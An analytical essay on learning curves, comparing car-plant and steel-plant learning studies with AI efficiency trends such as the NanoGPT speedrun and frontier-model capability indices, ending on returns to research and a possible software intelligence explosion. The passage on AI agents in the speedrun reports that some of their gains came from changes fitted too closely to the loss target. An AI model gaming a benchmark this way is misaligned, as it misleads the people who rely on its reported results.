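The strike explains the fall in 1987 and much of the rebound in 1988. If we skip 1987, productivity grew by 13% in the first year and then by about 6% a year for the next two. Productivity in the second half of each year also grew fastest at the start, by 10% between 1985 and 1986. These averages are too coarse to rule out a short acceleration in the opening months, but they give little support to a peak in month 40.

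Counting from September 1984, month 40 is December 1987, a few months after the strike and around the time the plant was hiring for a third shift. A third shift runs the same machines for more hours, so productivity can rise without any learning. Between the first halves of 1986 and 1989, output rose by 28%, while the workforce grew by 12% and capital by 3%. The Spanish car market was also expanding then. The error-correction model allowed for the strike and for one month of disruption from the new shift, but it measured capital by the value of the machines, not the hours they ran. Some of the growth around month 40 may therefore reflect a busier plant.

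### A model in which mistakes multiply

The rival Bayesian model can also produce an S-shaped curve, but for a different reason. *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1995) models a worker who chooses a setting for each task, such as the speed of a production line. The best setting varies from run to run around an average the worker doesn't know. After each run, the worker sees what the best setting would have been and revises their estimate of the average using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief with new evidence.

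Expected efficiency after τ runs is

M × (1 − u − s)^N

where M is the efficiency with perfect settings, N is the number of tasks, s is the variance of the random variation and u is the worker's remaining uncertainty about the average. If the uncertainty starts at u₀, it falls according to

u = 1/(1/u₀ + τ/s)

With a single task, gains shrink from the start because each run teaches the worker less than the one before. With many tasks, mistakes multiply. If a job has ten tasks and the worker does each at 80% of its best, overall efficiency is 0.8^10, or 11% of the maximum. Raising every task to 90% brings it to 35%, and raising every task to 100% adds another 65 points. Efficiency therefore speeds up at first if

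u₀ > 2(1 − s)/(N + 1)

For example, if u₀ is 0.2 and s is 0.1, the job needs at least nine tasks.

This acceleration does not involve learning to learn, because progress on each task slows from the start. It also disappears on a logarithmic scale, where the product of the tasks becomes a sum, so percentage growth falls throughout.

Jovanovic and Nyarko fitted the model to twelve learning curves, including those of surgeons, insurance agents, munitions workers and a steel plant. The fitted values meet the condition for acceleration in only two cases, insurance sales and the harder part of the surgeons' work. They say learning seldom speeds up at first in practice. But their fitted curves often rose faster at first than the data did, so some people started more slowly than the model allows.

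The curves alone cannot show how many tasks a job has. For a flight-control simulator, the model explained 93.1% of the variation with six tasks and 92.6% with 77. The model allows no acceleration with six tasks, but with 77 it allows a little at the very start.

Their steel data contain a clearer slow start. Monthly productivity in a new steel-finishing process, as a share of its level in month 23, was 0.34, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.54 in the first four months. Growth rose from 12% to 16% and then 23% a month, before dropping to 2% in the fifth month. Of the two versions of the mixed equation, only the logarithmic one can produce this pattern. But productivity stayed between 0.63 and 0.79 from month 9 to month 20, then jumped to 0.96 in month 21. That looks more like the staircase McNerney and colleagues found in their simulations than a smooth S-shape.

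People learning a skill can also pause and then speed up. Jovanovic and Nyarko describe an 1899 study by Bryan and Harter, in which telegraph operators got better at receiving Morse code for 16 weeks and then stopped improving for several more. They began improving again in week 24 and doubled their productivity over the next 16 weeks. The Bayesian model can produce such a plateau if the job combines an easy task, which people master quickly, with a complicated one that brings gains later.

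### A second car plant

In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2012) followed a different car plant through a production year in which it made nearly 200,000 cars. The carmaker had just redesigned the car, rearranged the assembly line and organised the workers into teams, so the plant was in many ways starting again.

They measured defects per car because line speed, which largely determines unit cost, often changed with demand and the calendar. The same problem could affect the Spanish plant's productivity figures.

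Defects fell from about 70 per car to about 20 in the first eight weeks, then more slowly to about 10 by the end of the year. (The paper's introduction gives the early fall as more than 80%, but these figures imply about 70%.) Progress also slows when measured in cars per thousand defects, which rose from 14 to 50 in the first eight weeks and took the rest of the year to reach 100.

A constant learning rate can account for this slowdown. Levitt and colleagues estimated an exponent of about 0.3, which means that defects fell by 19% with each doubling of cumulative output. Cumulative output grew about a hundredfold in the first eight weeks, which implies a 75% fall in defects. Their curve explained 96% of the variation in the weekly data. When they added a time trend, they found no sign of improvement beyond what the number of cars built could explain. The mixed learning equation could describe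 a plant whose output grew this quickly only with its effort term.

Independent quality audits support the result. Inspectors checked 15 to 20 finished cars a day for hundreds of possible faults, and the audit scores also improved by about 70% in the first eight to ten weeks. Workers are therefore unlikely to have just stopped reporting defects.

However, Levitt and colleagues left out the first few weeks, when the plant built only a few dozen prototypes a week and defect counts were extremely high and variable. Any slow start in those weeks would be missing from their results, just as the first two years are missing from the Spanish data.

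### Other causes of a slow start

Companies often spend heavily at first on training, extra engineers and getting new machines to work. Jovanovic and Nyarko point out that this spending has lasting effects that can look like learning by doing. If a machine works badly for three months and engineers then fix it, productivity jumps, but the jump does not show that anyone has become a faster learner. This may have happened in the first months at the steel plant.

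Energy technologies can start slowly for a related reason. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, a review by Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021), explains that the experience curve applies only once a technology is on the market, and that costs may even rise before then. Some modellers therefore hold the cost constant until total capacity passes a threshold. If a forecaster's data run from the first prototypes into commercial production, learning may seem to speed up simply because the technology has reached the market.

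The second car plant shows that inherited experience can have the same effect. It added a second shift seven weeks after the first, and the new workers immediately had lower defect rates than the first shift. Levitt and colleagues concluded that most of the knowledge was in the plant's equipment and organisation. The second shift's defect rate then stayed flat for several weeks while its own cumulative output grew rapidly. Later, the rate fell faster with each doubling of that output. An analyst who counted only that shift's cars would therefore see the learning rate rise, which is the false acceleration that the Stanford-B curve corrects.

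Averaging can also create an S-shape. Suppose ten teams each make one big improvement in their first month and none afterwards. If one team starts in month one, two in month two, four in month three, two in month four and one in month five, the plant's total monthly gain peaks in month three, even though no team's learning speeds up. The insurance data have some of this problem, because the agents were hired at slightly different times.

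Adding up the costs of different components has the opposite effect, because the components whose costs fall most slowly come to make up most of the total. Ouassou and colleagues give the example of a hydrogen electrolyser, a device that splits water using electricity. One part with a learning rate of 18% made up 51% of the cost at first, but only 24% after production had grown a thousandfold. The learning rate of the whole device therefore falls, so adding up component costs cannot explain a slow start and could hide a modest learning-to-learn effect.

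### From a fixed product to a changing one

Sáenz and Salas ended the Spanish data before the new car because they expected a change of car model to alter the relationship between inputs and output. The estimated ceiling therefore applies to one car and one way of making it.

Even that ceiling is uncertain, because it is hard to tell a true ceiling from a pause with seven years of data. Spiegel and Hendel (2013), in *Tweaking and the Horndal effect*, studied a plant whose output doubled over almost 12 years, or about 6% a year, although production conditions changed little. After allowing for investment and an incentive plan, they attributed much of the gain to continual small experiments. The effect is named after a Swedish ironworks where, according to Levitt and colleagues, output per hour rose by about 2% a year for 15 years without new investment.

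AI developers replace their methods and products far more often than a carmaker does. *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) models a producer in this position. Each technology can only become so productive, so long-run growth requires switching to better ones. But switching makes some of the producer's expertise useless, and a bigger leap loses more of it. The expected drop in productivity can even stop the producer from switching.

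The second car plant had this kind of setback when it introduced two more versions of its car during the year. Both started with many more defects than the cars already in production. The second version caught up within four weeks, but the third still had about 16 defects per car at the end of the year, compared with about 8 for the others. Starting production of the third version also raised defects on the first by almost 30%.

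If the plant had been learning to learn across products, each new version should have improved faster with each doubling of cumulative output than the last. The exponents were about 0.3 for the first version and 0.2 for the later ones, equivalent to learning rates of 19% and 13%. Although this comparison is somewhat biased against the later versions, because their production counts leave out experience carried over from earlier ones, it shows no sign of faster learning.

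The Spanish plant also improved much more slowly than AI might. Its 46% gain took six to seven years, whereas an AI field whose efficiency triples every year gains that much in about four months. To keep up that rate, the field would have to complete nearly three such curves a year. Its growth rate therefore depends mainly on how often new methods arrive, how much each one adds and how much knowledge carries over. If new methods arrive at regular intervals and each raises efficiency by the same percentage, long-run growth is constant, even if progress within each method follows an S-curve.

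In a comment published with Jovanovic and Nyarko's 1995 paper, Zvi Griliches argued that any one learning activity eventually brings diminishing returns, but people move on to new tasks once they have learned the old ones, so their learning as a whole need not slow down. A researcher looking for learning to learn in a changing field would have to compare successive methods and check whether each one improves faster than the last for the same effort. The Spanish study followed one car on one production line, so a forecaster can use its equation for AI but not its values of γ and λ.

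## Testing whether the learning rate has changed in AI

If AI researchers have learned to learn, the same amount of work should now bring a larger gain in efficiency than it used to. Forecasters can test this by comparing the learning exponent across successive parts of the record, without fitting the full mixed model. The NanoGPT speedrun provides unusually clean data. The evidence on the largest AI models covers more of what forecasters care about but is much harder to interpret.

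### Comparing exponents in successive windows

The test starts by dividing the record into windows with several observations each. Within each window,

local exponent = change in log A / change in log X

If efficiency triples while experience grows tenfold, the exponent is ln 3 / ln 10, or 0.48. If efficiency then triples again while experience grows only fivefold, the exponent is 0.68, and the learning rate has risen from 28% to 38%.

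The next step is to compare a straight line with one whose slope changes once. The line with a bend always fits at least as well, so a closer fit alone is weak evidence that the slope changed. An analyst who doesn't know when the change happened will also try many dates and keep the best one, so it is easy to find a bend in noise. The Quandt likelihood ratio test accounts for this search by setting a higher threshold than a test at a single date chosen in advance. Hindcasting with both lines is a simpler safeguard.

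Noise limits how small a change the test can find. The standard error of a window's exponent is σ/√(Σx²), where σ is the standard deviation of the yearly noise and x is the yearly change in log experience. In the invented five-year example used earlier to fit a curve, σ was 0.07 and Σx² was 10.85, so the standard error is about 0.02, and comparing two such windows could reveal a change of about 0.06. But if each yearly efficiency figure could easily be off by a factor of 1.65, which is modest for AI, then σ is 0.5. The exponent would have to change by more than 0.4, for example from 0.56 to 1, before the analyst could be fairly confident that it had changed.

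When hours of research are available, there is a third check, which is how much effort each further gain takes. If X is cumulative effort and r is returns to research, the experience curve implies that

effort for a 1% gain ≈ 0.01 × X/r

If r is constant, the effort needed for each 1% efficiency gain grows in proportion to the total effort so far. The table shows what other patterns would mean.

| Effort per 1% gain when cumulative effort doubles | Returns to research (r) | Efficiency growth if yearly effort stays the same |
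|---|---|---|
| Doubles | constant | slows |
| Rises, but less than doubles | rises | slows |
| Stays the same | doubles | constant |
| Falls | more than doubles | speeds up |

The value of r can rise even while progress slows. Constant effort per gain produces the plain time trend. The logarithmic version of the mixed model makes the stronger prediction that effort per gain falls in a young field.

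### The speedrun so far

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun race to train a language model of about 124 million parameters until its loss on a sample of web text falls to 3.28. They must all use eight Nvidia H100 chips and text from the same public collection, FineWeb, but they may change the model's design, the code and the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training. Because the target, text collection and hardware stay the same, the series of record times avoids most of the changes in measurement that make longer AI records hard to compare over time.

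Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists later times down to 39.9 seconds, which is the 92nd record if the count continues from 77. It then reports a time of 6.7 seconds on 28 October 2026, which brings the total gain to about 400-fold.

Progress has been very uneven over time. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record reached 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed near there until July, and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds in three months.

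| Period | Record at start and end | Approximate growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 min to 3 min | 60-fold |
| January to July 2025 | about 3 min | almost none |
| July to October 2025 | 3 min to 2 min 20 s | 2.5-fold |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 2 min 20 s to 1 min 26 s | 3-fold |
| March to October 2026, before Brunborg's record | 1 min 26 s to 40 s | almost 4-fold |

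The growth rate rises from mid-2025, as it would with learning to learn. It would also rise if people put in more work, and contributors did set records more often at first, going from about five a month between July and October 2025 to about seven a month over the next five months. We can't separate these explanations using calendar time, so the test needs a measure of experience.

### Slowing down or holding steady

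Record number is the easiest measure of experience to get. A break test on a log-log plot of training time against record number finds the biggest change at record 12, where the slope goes from −0.80 to −0.53. The learning rate, meaning the reduction in training time for each doubling of the number of records, therefore falls from 43% to 31%. This looks like diminishing returns, with contributors using up the easy improvements and then working to save seconds.

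However, the average percentage gain per record and the estimated human work per 1% gain (around 16 hours) have both been roughly steady since early 2025. On this reading, returns stopped diminishing more than a year ago.

Brunborg's list of times makes it possible to see how both can be true of the same contest. The slopes below simply join the first and last record in each window. (Record 21 appears with two times because the organisers changed the timing method and updated the software.)

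| Records | Time in seconds | Average cut per record | Log-log slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | 2,700 to about 300 | 18% | −0.9 |
| 12 to 21 | about 300 to 176 | 6% | −0.95 |
| 21 to 40 | 180.8 to 141.5 | 1.3% | −0.38 |
| 40 to 78 | 141.5 to 85.6 | 1.3% | −0.75 |
| 78 to 91 | 85.6 to 67.6 | 1.8% | −1.5 |

The later records have an overall slope of −0.53, but the local slope first flattened and then steepened. Most of the steepening would occur even if every record cut the time by the same percentage, because each doubling of the record number takes in more records. If every record cuts the time by 1.3%, the size of the local slope is 0.013 times the record number, so it rises from 0.39 at record 30 to 0.78 at record 60.

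In a hindcast, a constant percentage cut per record predicts better than an experience curve that counts records. Extending the experience curve's log-log slope from records 21 to 40 gives a forecast of 110 seconds for record 78, while extending the 1.3% cut per record gives 87 seconds. The actual time was 85.6 seconds. The experience curve would therefore have badly underestimated progress, as we would expect if learning to learn were happening.

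But the amount of work behind each record varies, because contributors decide how much to include in a submission. A contributor who submits every 1% improvement as soon as it works will produce a steady gain per record, even if each improvement takes ten times as long as the last. Others combine many changes in one record. Record 92, which cut the time by 41%, included a new optimizer, lower-precision arithmetic, a lookup table with 84.6 million rows and several changes to the model's design. The number of records also leaves out ideas that failed.

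### Counting the hours

Hours of work are a better measure for this test, but nobody logged them at the time. Two prolific contributors, who had set 25 of the first 82 records between them, later estimated that six of those records took about 142 hours in total. The six records saved 9.8%, so each 1% took about 14 hours. An AI model estimated the effort behind every record from its code and discussion, which came to 10 hours per 1%. Its estimates tended to be lower than the contributors' own, and correcting for that gives 16 hours per 1%.

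With the corrected estimates, people spent about 1,650 hours on the first 82 records. Only about 330 of those hours came before record 19, when each 1% took little more than an hour. From record 19 to record 82, the time fell from 188.5 to 81.2 seconds, so efficiency rose 2.3-fold while cumulative effort rose fivefold. The average value of r over that stretch is

ln 2.32 / ln 4.95 = 0.53

If the speedrun's learning exponent, r, had stayed at 0.53, a 1% gain would have taken about 6 hours at the start of the stretch and 31 hours at the end. Each 1% gain instead took a steady 16 hours, which at face value means that r has risen nearly fivefold since early 2025, from about 0.2 to about 1.0.

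There is good reason to doubt this result, because the count of hours starts at zero even though the contributors drew on published research and their own earlier experience. As with the Stanford-B curve, leaving out earlier experience makes a constant exponent appear to rise. If the true total was 1,000 hours higher throughout, a constant r of about 1.2 fits the same gain, and the hours needed for a 1% improvement only double over the period. An extra 1,000 hours is not much, given that one of the two contributors spent about 500 hours over a year just thinking and talking about ideas, which the total leaves out.

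The estimates might also fail to show a doubling of effort. For record 46, the contributor remembered spending 40 hours on reading and experiments, but the AI model estimated 7 from the small change to the code. The correction for its low estimates is based on the same six records and could plausibly be anything from 1.07 to 2.62. If the later records needed more failed attempts that left no trace in the code, the AI model would have underestimated their effort more than that of the earlier ones, making effort look steadier than it was.

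The two contributors' accounts of their own work are more direct evidence. They said that their tools and intuition had improved with practice, which is a form of learning to learn, but that good ideas had become harder to find. Neither felt that the time needed for an improvement had fallen overall, and most of their time went into ideas that failed. The speedrun therefore probably does have a learning-to-learn effect, which roughly offsets the growing scarcity of ideas, so that constant effort produces constant growth.

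### Early speed as catching up

Progress in the first months ran at a pace of 60-fold a year, so later progress would look like a slowdown whatever happened next. Much of that early progress came from existing ideas. Sorting the first 77 records by origin, which takes some judgement, shows that contributors imported or adapted nearly all of the first 20 improvements from papers and software libraries. The only clear invention among those 20 was Muon, an optimizer that developers of much larger models have since adopted. About a third of the later records were inventions.

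| Origin of the idea | Share of the 31-fold gain |
|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | 6.7-fold |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0-fold |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6-fold |

The three figures multiply to about 31. Record 12, where the break test finds the bend, is a good example of an imported idea. The contributor switched to FlexAttention, a newly released software tool, and got a 30% speed-up. The speedrun's hours don't include the large amount of work that went into writing the tool. By the earlier effort estimates, an imported idea takes about 2 hours per 1% gain, while an invented one takes roughly eight times as long.

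The bend at record 12 may therefore have little to do with a change in how fast anyone learns. When a contest starts from an old method, entrants will improve on it quickly until they have adopted what the rest of the field already knows, and then progress only as fast as new research. A test for learning to learn should exclude this catch-up period or count the outside research as effort.

Catching up also explains why yearly rates from the speedrun vary so much. The 31-fold gain took 22 months, or about 6.5-fold a year. But many of the ideas date from after GPT-2 appeared in 2019, so it makes more sense to spread the gain over the seven years to 2026, which gives only about 1.6-fold a year. Nearly all the saving came from doing fewer operations, so this is close to a rate for training efficiency. It also matches the 1.58-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments imply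 for models trained with about 10^18 operations, although those experiments cover 2012 to 2023.

The match is partly luck, because for 2019 to 2023, the period that both cover, the speedrun rate implies a total gain of 6.8-fold and the experiments imply 2.85-fold. Some of the speedrun's tricks may work only for this model and this loss target, and the experiments may have missed some real improvements. Neither figure includes gains from better training text. Including them raises the speedrun rate to around 2.2-fold a year, but that estimate depends on uncertain details of how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

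The long-run rate is also sensitive to single records. Repeating the seven-year calculation with Brunborg's 6.7 seconds gives 2.4-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold.

### Sudden jumps in a record

Brunborg's improvement was larger than all the other improvements since the start of 2025 combined. The central processors in the speedrun's computers had been mostly idle during training, so Brunborg used them to build a huge table of which words tend to follow which short sequences in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some passages that appear only a few times in that text, such as a speech from *The Merchant of Venice*, the loss fell from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2.

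This is a real gain under the contest's rules, but it depended on hardware and text that earlier contestants had left unused. It does not show that people had become faster at finding improvements. Adding it to the last window of the test would sharply raise the exponent because of a single idea.

To judge how unusual such a jump is, we can look at longer records from other contests. The speedrun borrows its name from video games, where players compete to finish a game in the least time. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected 1,731 records in 25 categories of these contests and fitted

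log(size of the next improvement) = α + β × log(number of records so far)

where the size is the logarithm of the old time divided by the new one. A β of zero means that every record cuts the time by the same percentage on average. If β is −1, the times follow an experience curve in record number. Below −1, improvements shrink so fast that the times can never fall below some positive limit.

In the games, β averaged −0.93, so each doubling of the number of records made the next improvement about 48% smaller. For machine learning, Erdil and Sevilla used error rates on 435 benchmarks and measured improvement in log-odds instead of time. They found a β of −0.57, so each doubling made the next improvement about 33% smaller. They took this to mean that the benchmarks were far from their limits. The series were short, with at most 13 improvements, and the data were not enough to determine whether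 a power law or another kind of decline fitted best.

Improvements normally shrink as records accumulate, but the speedrun's improvements stayed about the same size between records 21 and 78 (β of about zero). This is some evidence that something offset diminishing returns, whether better research methods, more effort per record or larger bundles.

Erdil and Sevilla also show why record number can be a very poor guide to the number of attempts. If people search at random, as in Muth's model, the total number of attempts needed grows about 2.7 times with each new record. If they also made attempts at a constant rate, the gaps between records would soon become very long. Erdil and Sevilla found gaps that were steady or grew only slowly, so random search at a constant rate cannot describe these contests. It also cannot describe the NanoGPT speedrun, where even 20 records would have required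 hundreds of millions of attempts.

Under their model, an improvement ten times larger than the recent ones should happen about once in 50 records. But the improvement in record 92 was about 30 times larger than the average of the previous 13 in logarithmic terms, and Brunborg's was about 100 times larger. Two such jumps in a row would be very unlikely under the model, so something in the process has probably changed. Still, two records are not enough to tell a new era of faster research from a pair of lucky finds. There are also few past cases to learn from, since only a few of the 25 game categories had a clear break in trend and none seemed to have two.

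### AI agents in the contest

By early 2026, four of the speedrun's records credited an AI agent alongside a human. Their gains ranged from 0.5% to 1.3%, similar to other recent records, and none of the ideas was especially deep. One agent did discover that the software had failed to apply a setting for months.

More controlled trials give a better idea of what agents can do alone. In one set, six models each started from record 78 with a budget of up to $10,000 for computing and model use. After repeated runs to remove gains due to chance, Claude Opus 4.8's improvements were worth about 1.5% and GPT-5.5's about 1%. The same money spent on human work at $150 an hour would have bought a gain of about 4%. The older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only 50% to 60% of the gains from the two best models. Some of the rest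 came from changes fitted too closely to the exact loss target, such as freezing part of the network just before the model reached it.

Newer models do much better. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, from the AI company Prime Intellect, covers 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimizer. GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, Opus 4.8 closed 39%, and Claude Fable 5 closed 82%. Prime Intellect found that agents were very good at searching through settings and combining known methods, but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed fresh human records to build on.

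Human hours are becoming a worse measure of effort for the windowed test. If agents take over the searching, the human hours behind each 1% gain will fall even if the total work does not, and r will appear to rise. An analyst would have to include the agents' work, at least by converting both kinds of effort into money.

### Evidence from frontier models

The speedrun model is tiny by current standards, and contestants train it in seconds. Nobody outside the companies that build the most capable models can repeat their training with old and new methods, so researchers have to infer efficiency from test results.

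*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests whether the learning rate has changed in AI using two stages. It first puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by assuming that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The score follows an S-curve, near 0% when the benchmark is much too hard for the model and near 100% when it is much too easy. Because the benchmarks tested overlapping sets of models, the method can compare an early model with a recent one even if they took none of the same tests.

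The second stage separates efficiency from computation:

capability = k × ln(training computation) + q

Here k is how much capability a model gains from more computation with the same methods, and q stands for the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the paper compares models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA, each of which used one training recipe. The average is 0.168. Among leading models, q rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

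e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

a year. The uncertainty is large, because k sits in an exponent and the three generations disagree about it. With k from LLaMA 2 the factor is about 4, and with k from LLaMA 3.1 it is about 20. Including the statistical error, the range runs from 1 to 50.

To detect acceleration, the paper fits a line with one bend to the capability scores of leading models and flags a speed-up if the slope at least doubles. In simulations with moderate noise, this method detected a true doubling within two to three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the slope had not changed. Even if the method detected every doubling, an alarm would raise a forecaster's probability of a doubling from 50% to only 72%.

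On the real data, the method placed the bend in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 units a year afterwards. The later rate is 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the threshold.

Later work has strengthened the case that capabilities sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, to four measures of capability. It then compares the curves by hindcasting up to six months ahead. The four measures are

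- Epoch's own Capabilities Index, built by the same method as the Rosetta Stone scale;
- the length of the tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR;
- an index of mathematics tests;
- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

The first three measures show strong evidence of acceleration. The best description overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML shows no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. It also allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not been training for that setting. The three measures that show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can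 train models on huge numbers of problems. Progress in other areas may have sped up less.

Epoch AI estimates that leading models have gained 14 points a year on the Capabilities Index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An earlier Epoch AI analysis split the record at April 2024 instead and found gains of about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it.

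The growth rate does not seem to have kept rising since. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024. At 14 points a year, the leading score would have reached about 165 two years later. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The leading score rose at about 18 points a year in the first seven months and about 13 in the next 17. These rates are rough because the scores are uncertain by a few points, but they look more like a single increase in 2024 than steady acceleration.

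### From capability to a learning rate

A doubling in capability growth does not by itself show learning to learn. To estimate a learning rate, a forecaster has to convert capability growth into efficiency growth and then compare that with the growth of experience.

The equation with k and q shows how uncertain the first step is. Suppose training computation grew fivefold a year both before and after April 2024. With k at 0.168, the extra computation adds 0.27 units of capability a year. The remaining capability growth is 0.08 units a year before the bend and 0.42 after it, so efficiency growth would have jumped from 1.6-fold to 12-fold a year. But if reasoning methods made computation more productive, raising k from 0.168 to about 0.38, the same capability record fits with no change in the growth of q. The Rosetta Stone paper assumes that k stays constant and says that it lacks the data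 to test this.

A capability index also doesn't count the extra computation that reasoning models use for every answer, so the index can rise faster without any gain in efficiency.

OpenAI's figures suggest that the acceleration came from a different source than earlier progress. In November 2026 the company published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came from post-training and reasoning. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had improved a lot by GPT-6.2. The figures have weaknesses, including a change in how the models divide text into tokens and a small test set.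 Still, an analyst who used pretraining loss would have seen progress stall while the capability indices rose faster.

This resembles a factory introducing a new product more than one learning faster how to make its old product. Developers had done little reinforcement learning on reasoning problems before 2024, so the easiest improvements were still available. Progress was also fast in the early months of the speedrun, for a similar reason. Comparing reasoning models with earlier ones is the right kind of test for learning to learn across methods, and the second method did improve faster than the first. But the comparison covers only two methods, and effort was not constant, because developers moved a great deal of money, staff and computation into the new one.

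The second step concerns the growth of experience. If efficiency growth rose from threefold to sixfold a year while growth in research effort rose from 3.2-fold to about 6.7-fold, the learning exponent would stay at 0.94 and the acceleration would come entirely from spending.

Outsiders cannot check whether the learning rate has changed, because companies do not publish the figures needed. Even when METR assessed the acceleration of AI research at Anthropic in November 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to Globaia.

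## Telling learning to learn from AI doing the research

AI efficiency growth can speed up for three reasons. People may put more work into research. The same work may start to bring larger gains, so that the learning exponent rises. Or AI systems may do more of the research themselves, so each efficiency gain adds to the research effort that produces the next one. Only a rising exponent is learning to learn, but all three change the curve of efficiency over time in the same way.

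The forecast depends on what causes the speed-up. A speed-up that comes from hiring and investment ends when budgets stop growing, but it can continue on a fixed budget if AI systems do the research.

### What each cause looks like in the data

An analyst needs two counts of research effort to tell learning to learn apart from AI doing the research. One should count human work alone, and the other should also include AI work.

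| Cause of faster growth | Total effort | Exponent against total effort | Exponent against human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do more research | grows faster | unchanged | unchanged |
| Learning to learn | need not change | rises | rises |
| AI does more of the research | grows faster | unchanged | rises |

Suppose a company has put 100 units of effort into research so far, and its learning exponent is always 0.7. In the first year its staff add 50 units. Cumulative effort rises by half, so efficiency rises by a factor of 1.5^0.7, or 1.33. In the second year the staff add another 50 and AI systems add 100. Cumulative effort doubles from 150 to 300, and efficiency rises by a factor of 1.62. An analyst who counts only the staff sees effort rise from 150 to 200 in the second year and calculates an exponent of 1.69. The learning rate appears to jump from 38% to 69%, although the true exponent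 is still 0.7.

Counting total effort corrects this mistake but does not distinguish a hiring boom from AI doing the research, because the exponent stays constant in both cases. To tell them apart, the analyst has to find where the extra effort comes from. If a company gets more research out of the same staff and chips because its models need less compute to run, efficiency gains are feeding back into research effort.

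### An experience curve from growth economics

The research equation in *GATE* has the same form as one that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity in whole economies. In its simplest version, written for the gain in efficiency instead of its percentage growth, Jones's equation is

dA/dt = A^φ × R

where A is efficiency and R is current research effort. The constant φ sets how past progress affects new progress. If φ is zero, a unit of effort always adds the same amount of efficiency. A positive φ means that it adds more as efficiency rises, and a negative φ means that it adds less. (This φ equals one minus the φ in *GATE*.)

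Dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up over time gives

A^(1−φ) / (1−φ) = S

where S is cumulative research effort, including whatever effort produced the starting level. For φ below 1, efficiency is therefore proportional to S^r, with

r = 1/(1−φ)

The result is an experience curve with a constant exponent, as in *GATE* before its limit applies. The exponent is the returns to research, r. A φ of −1 gives an r of 0.5, a φ of 0 gives 1, and a φ of 0.5 gives 2.

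So past discoveries can make research easier without any learning to learn. When φ is 0.5, each unit of effort adds more efficiency than the last, but the percentage gain per unit keeps shrinking and the exponent stays at 2. The exponent rises only if φ rises or is already at least 1. When φ is exactly 1, each unit of effort brings the same percentage gain, as in the NanoGPT speedrun since early 2025 if we take the estimated hours at face value. When φ is above 1, progress accelerates even if effort stays constant.

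### When efficiency feeds back into effort

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort doubles too. In suitable units,

A = S^r and dS/dt = A

The growth rate of efficiency is r times the growth rate of S. Since S grows at the rate A/S, or S^(r−1), the growth rate of efficiency is r × S^(r−1).

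| Cumulative effort | Growth rate if r = 0.7 | Growth rate if r = 1 | Growth rate if r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 2.59 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 5.18 |

If r is 0.7, the growth rate has halved by the time cumulative effort has grown tenfold, and each doubling of efficiency takes 35% longer than the last. If r is 1.3, the growth rate has doubled by that point, and each doubling of efficiency takes 15% less time than the last. With r at 1.3, the equation also reaches infinite efficiency after 3.3 units of time, so it must stop describing any real process before then. Efficiency plotted against cumulative effort on log-log axes is a straight line in both cases, so growth can accelerate without any change in the exponent.

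Whether r is above or below 1 matters most in the long run. If r is 0.9, a tenfold rise in cumulative effort lowers the growth rate by only about a fifth. If r is 1.1, the same rise increases the growth rate by about a quarter. A few noisy years of data would hardly be enough to distinguish the two cases.

Progress can also speed up for a while when r is below 1. Suppose cumulative effort stands at 100, people add 20 units a year and r is 0.7. Efficiency grows at a rate of 0.14. If AI systems then start adding 80 units a year, the growth rate jumps to 0.70. It then falls to about 0.52 by the time cumulative effort has doubled, even though the AI systems keep getting more efficient. A sudden speed-up after automation is therefore poor evidence that the acceleration will last.

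### Estimates of the returns to research

In a "software intelligence explosion", better software alone would compress several years of AI progress into one. The dispute over whether this could happen is largely about whether r exceeds 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that it probably does, and that fully automating AI research could therefore set off an explosion. Davidson and Houlden modelled the process in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, keeping computation for experiments fixed and letting research labour grow in proportion to software efficiency. Their results depend on r, the initial speed-up from automation, the distance to the limits of software and the diminishing returns to parallel work.

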